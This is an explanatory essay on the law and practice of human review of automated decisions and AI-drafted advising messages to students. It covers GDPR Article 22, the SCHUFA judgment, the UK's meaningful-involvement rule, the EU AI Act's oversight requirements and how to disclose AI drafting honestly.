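Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects on a person or affect them to a similar degree. An organisation can make such a decision only if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented.

*OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a judgment of the EU's Court of Justice usually called the SCHUFA judgment, made it harder for organisations to avoid the rule on "solely" automated decisions by having an employee sign each one. SCHUFA is a German company that scores how likely people are to repay a loan. A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the judgment, after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA told her the score but kept secret how it weighted her data, and said that its clients made the actual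 decisions.

The court held that calculating the score can itself be the automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The judges also saw a gap in protection if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision. SCHUFA would owe OQ no explanation because it would not have made the decision, and the bank could not give her one because it did not know how the score worked.

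The result depended on a factual finding about what banks did with the scores (Verfassungsblog, 2023). Suppose a German university buys risk scores from a company and uses them to decide who keeps a scholarship. If staff withdraw the scholarship from 97 of 100 students with low scores, the score may well count as the decision, even though an employee signed every letter. If staff meet the students first and withdraw it from 60, it is much harder to argue that the score was the decision. The university's records could settle the question.

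Regulators enforce Article 22. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber nearly €825 million over automated decisions to disconnect drivers from its platform, according to *Automated decisions*, a notice from the French regulator CNIL. Uber said it would appeal and that its policies include human reviews, Sterling reports in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*.

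### "Meaningful human involvement" in the UK

The UK replaced its version of Article 22 on 5 February 2026. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Organisations may now make most such decisions, with tighter limits on those that use sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. If a decision is significant, the organisation must tell the person affected and let them comment on it, contest it and have a human intervene.

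These safeguards do not apply if a person was meaningfully involved, so a great deal depends on what "meaningful" covers. ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance from the data protection regulator, expects the reviewer to:

- review the decision at a point when they can still change it
- have real influence over the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to alter it
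- understand the system's logic, limits and risks
- consider the data and factors behind the decision

Under the draft guidance, these criteria apply to every decision, and organisations should record how the person was involved. In one of its examples of meaningful involvement, a clocking-in system flags an employee who is often late, and a manager reviews the data before issuing a warning.

Spot checks do not count as human review, because some decisions go out unchecked, and neither does designing the system. For significant decisions, it is therefore not enough for an adviser to set the rules in advance or to review only the cases that software passes on. It would also be hard to defend an adviser who approves a 75-word message after three seconds.

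None of this guidance is final. The regulator's consultation closed in May 2026, and Arnold & Porter expected a final version that summer. But ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), published on 13 November, still described the guidance as forthcoming. A statutory code, which courts will have to take into account, should follow in 2027. Ministers can also define by regulation which cases count as meaningful involvement.

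### Is a message to Lena a decision?

Most supportive messages probably fall outside these rules. An invitation to a review session does not change Lena's rights or her place on the course, and she can ignore it. But the regulator's draft lists access to education among the things a significant decision can affect, and gives grades and personalised learning as examples. It has no example of a drafted advising message, so the answers below are likely interpretations rather than settled law.

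| What the system does | Is it a significant decision? |
|---|---|
| Invites Lena to a review session open to everyone | Probably not |
| Recommends that she drop statistics | Probably not, because she decides |
| Chooses which 20 of 60 students get free tutoring | Possibly, because 40 lose an opportunity |
| Refuses her a hardship grant | Very probably |
| Sets her final grade | Very probably |

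In the tutoring example, if the risk model fills all 20 places, an adviser who carefully edits the 20 invitations has no influence on what happens to the other 40 students. A university that wants human involvement in this decision needs someone to review the selection.

The legal distinction between decisions and advice is also a poor guide to harm. A false statement about financial aid is only advice, but it could cost Lena as much as a refused grant. Other parts of the GDPR still apply to advice, including the requirement that personal data be accurate. A draft that says Lena missed two quizzes when she missed three contains inaccurate data about her.

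### What the EU AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act regulates the system as well as the decision. Article 14 requires providers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. This is a modest requirement, since flawed recommendations misled even the specially trained physicians in Pakistan.

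In education, the Act treats four uses as high-risk: deciding admissions, evaluating learning outcomes, assessing what level of education someone should receive, and detecting cheating in tests. The list doesn't name predicting who will fail a course, but this might count as evaluating learning outcomes, which includes using the results to steer a student's learning. The Act exempts some listed systems that do only narrow or preparatory work, but not those that profile people, as a student risk model does. A language model that only phrases a recommendation staff have already approved is much less likely to be high-risk.

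The high-risk rules do not apply yet. The EU postponed them through the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. The rules will apply to education and other listed fields from 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

| Rule | Position in December 2026 |
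|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 (EU) | In force since 2018 |
| Meaningful human involvement (UK) | In force since 5 February 2026 |
| ICO guidance on automated decisions | Draft |
| ICO statutory code on AI | Expected in 2027 |
| AI Act, high-risk education systems, including Article 14 | Applies from 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, machine-readable marking of AI text | In force, since 2 December 2026 for older systems |

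### Can oversight rules make things worse?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green argues that rules like these can do harm because people cannot do the checking that the rules assign to them. He says the rules therefore "legitimize government uses of faulty and controversial algorithms" without fixing the algorithms (quoted in Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025, *AI and Human Oversight*).

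Under the UK's 2025 Act, a student whose hardship grant is refused by software alone has a right to contest the refusal. If an adviser approved the refusal, the university can say that this right doesn't apply. An adviser's approval would not be meaningful if they hadn't read the case, so the student would still have the right, but the student would have to find out how the adviser had reviewed it. The university therefore has a reason to describe its review as more thorough than it is.

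Reed Smith's *ICO's AI code of practice on the horizon* reports that the ICO found many organisations that claimed to review automated recruitment decisions did so inconsistently or superficially. Arnold & Porter adds that several employers did not realise, or did not acknowledge, that they were making solely automated decisions.

The main reply to Green is that universities can test and support review. A university can plant errors in drafts to measure how many its own advisers catch, then give them more time or better information if they catch too few.

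Green would accept part of this. He proposes moving from human oversight to institutional oversight, in which an agency must justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that the proposed human review works. The public would then have a say before the agency adopted the algorithm. A university that relies on human review now and promises to audit it later is doing what Green criticises, so the reply answers him only if the university tests the review first and stops using the tool if the review keeps failing.

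Testing advisers also misses errors that can't be seen in any single message. An adviser who caught every error in individual drafts would not notice that the risk model overlooks part-time students, or that drafts to boys are less positive than drafts to girls, because someone has to compare hundreds of cases to see these patterns. For these errors, Green's argument for institutional oversight is stronger than the reply to it.

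### Who takes the blame?

Data protection law places responsibility on the organisation that decides how to use the data. Arnold & Porter notes that buying a tool does not transfer this responsibility to the vendor, and AdTech 3.0 makes the same point about handing work to an AI agent. Inside the organisation, though, a manager may find it easier to blame the adviser, whose name is on the message, than the software or the caseload.

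The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where a human operator can take the blame for a system they barely control. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Kandikatla and Radeljić cite a warning that involving both clinicians and patients in AI decisions could make scapegoats of them.

Suppose a university gives an adviser one hour to clear 40 drafts, and a full check takes three minutes. The adviser can check 20 properly or give each one 90 seconds. Either way, the university has decided that half the checking will not happen. If a wrong deadline gets through, it would be unfair to blame the adviser for carelessness. It would be fair if the adviser had enough time and the correct deadline on the screen, but approved the draft without reading it.

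An institution that wants its advisers to answer for drafts should give them enough time to make the checks it expects. It should also train them on the errors its own system makes, because they will not learn from a general course on AI that the drafts often omit financial aid. From December 2027, the AI Act will require organisations using high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

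An adviser's authority over drafts has to include the power to refuse them. Kandikatla and Radeljić describe authority as the independence to question and challenge the system's output. In an advising office, this means an adviser can discard a draft, or stop reviewing when the queue is too long, without missing a target. If advisers need a manager's permission to discard a draft but not to approve one, the office encourages them to approve.

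Advisers cannot make some checks themselves. Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, argues that British public authorities should have to inquire whether an AI system is suitable and reliable before relying on it heavily. Huq builds on a 1976 case about schools in Tameside, near Manchester. A minister had ordered the council to go ahead with plans to abolish its grammar schools, because he doubted that it could select pupils for them in time. One judge, Lord Diplock, thought the minister had not found out whether the council could make the selection in time without the teachers' help.

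By the same logic, a council that refuses housing support on a model's recommendation should know how often the model is wrong. A caseworker cannot work out the error rate from one file, so the council would have to supply it. However, courts intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought its inquiries sufficient, and they have not yet adopted the extension of this duty that Huq argues for.

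### What should the student be told?

Lena would rarely learn from the AI Act's required disclosures that AI drafted her advice. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) explains that providers must mark AI-generated text with a machine-readable label for software to detect. Organisations must visibly disclose AI text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. This duty does not cover an adviser's private message, because the message is not published.

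A university may hesitate to disclose more about its AI use than the law requires, because disclosure can make students value feedback less. In *AI or Human?* (2024), Nazaretsky and colleagues asked 457 university students to rate feedback before and after learning whether a person or an AI system had written it. Once they knew, they rated the AI feedback lower and preferred the human feedback more strongly. The study did not test how students would rate an AI draft that a named adviser had checked.

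That drop in ratings is a weak reason for silence. Students who later discover that their adviser's sympathetic message came from software may trust the next one less. They also need to know where the facts came from in order to correct them. An honest notice from Lena's adviser might read:

> I used software to draft this message from your quiz record and the financial aid rules. I checked those facts and edited the text. If anything is wrong, please reply to me.

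Each sentence in the notice has to be true of the message it accompanies. "I checked those facts" is false if the adviser only skimmed the draft, and "edited" is false if they sent it unchanged. A standard footer such as "reviewed by a member of staff" is false whenever nobody reviewed the message, so the software should add it only after the adviser has confirmed the checks. If the adviser wrote the message and used the software only to find the facts, the notice should say that instead.

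The message doesn't have to mention Lena's 0.42 probability of passing, which could discourage her. But a university covered by the GDPR should explain elsewhere, in plain language, that it predicts students' results and uses the predictions to decide whom to contact. Lena can also ask for her personal data, which would normally include the probability.

### Publishing the review step

An organisation can also explain its review to the public. In August 2025 the Crown Prosecution Service, which prosecutes criminal cases in England and Wales, published a transparency record for its review process, *Correspondence Drafting Tool*. The tool fills in a letter or email template with details from the case management system. GPT-4 simplifies the legal language and chooses the template when fixed rules cannot. Trained staff then review, amend and approve the draft in several stages.

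At the time, 30 people were using the tool, and it had handled 230 requests. The language model had produced about 19,850 tokens (word fragments), or 86 per request, which is roughly 65 words. It was apparently writing short passages within the templates, which are much less work to review than a whole letter written by a model.

The record lists invented statements and other errors as a main risk, and human checks, training and audits as the ways to control it. It contains no figures on whether these measures work.

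| Information | In the record? |
|---|---|
| What the model does and what data it receives | Yes |
| Who reviews the letters, and when | In outline |
| Training and audits | Yes, without results |
| Number of users and requests | Yes |
| Share of drafts sent unchanged | No |
| Time allowed for each review | No |
| Errors that reviewers caught or missed | No |

The missing figures may be hard to recover, because the tool deletes its data once a letter is final. Deletion protects victims and witnesses, but it also removes the draft that an auditor would compare with the letter. An advising office with the same policy could count the edits and record its audit results before deleting the text. It could then publish those totals without keeping or revealing any student's message.
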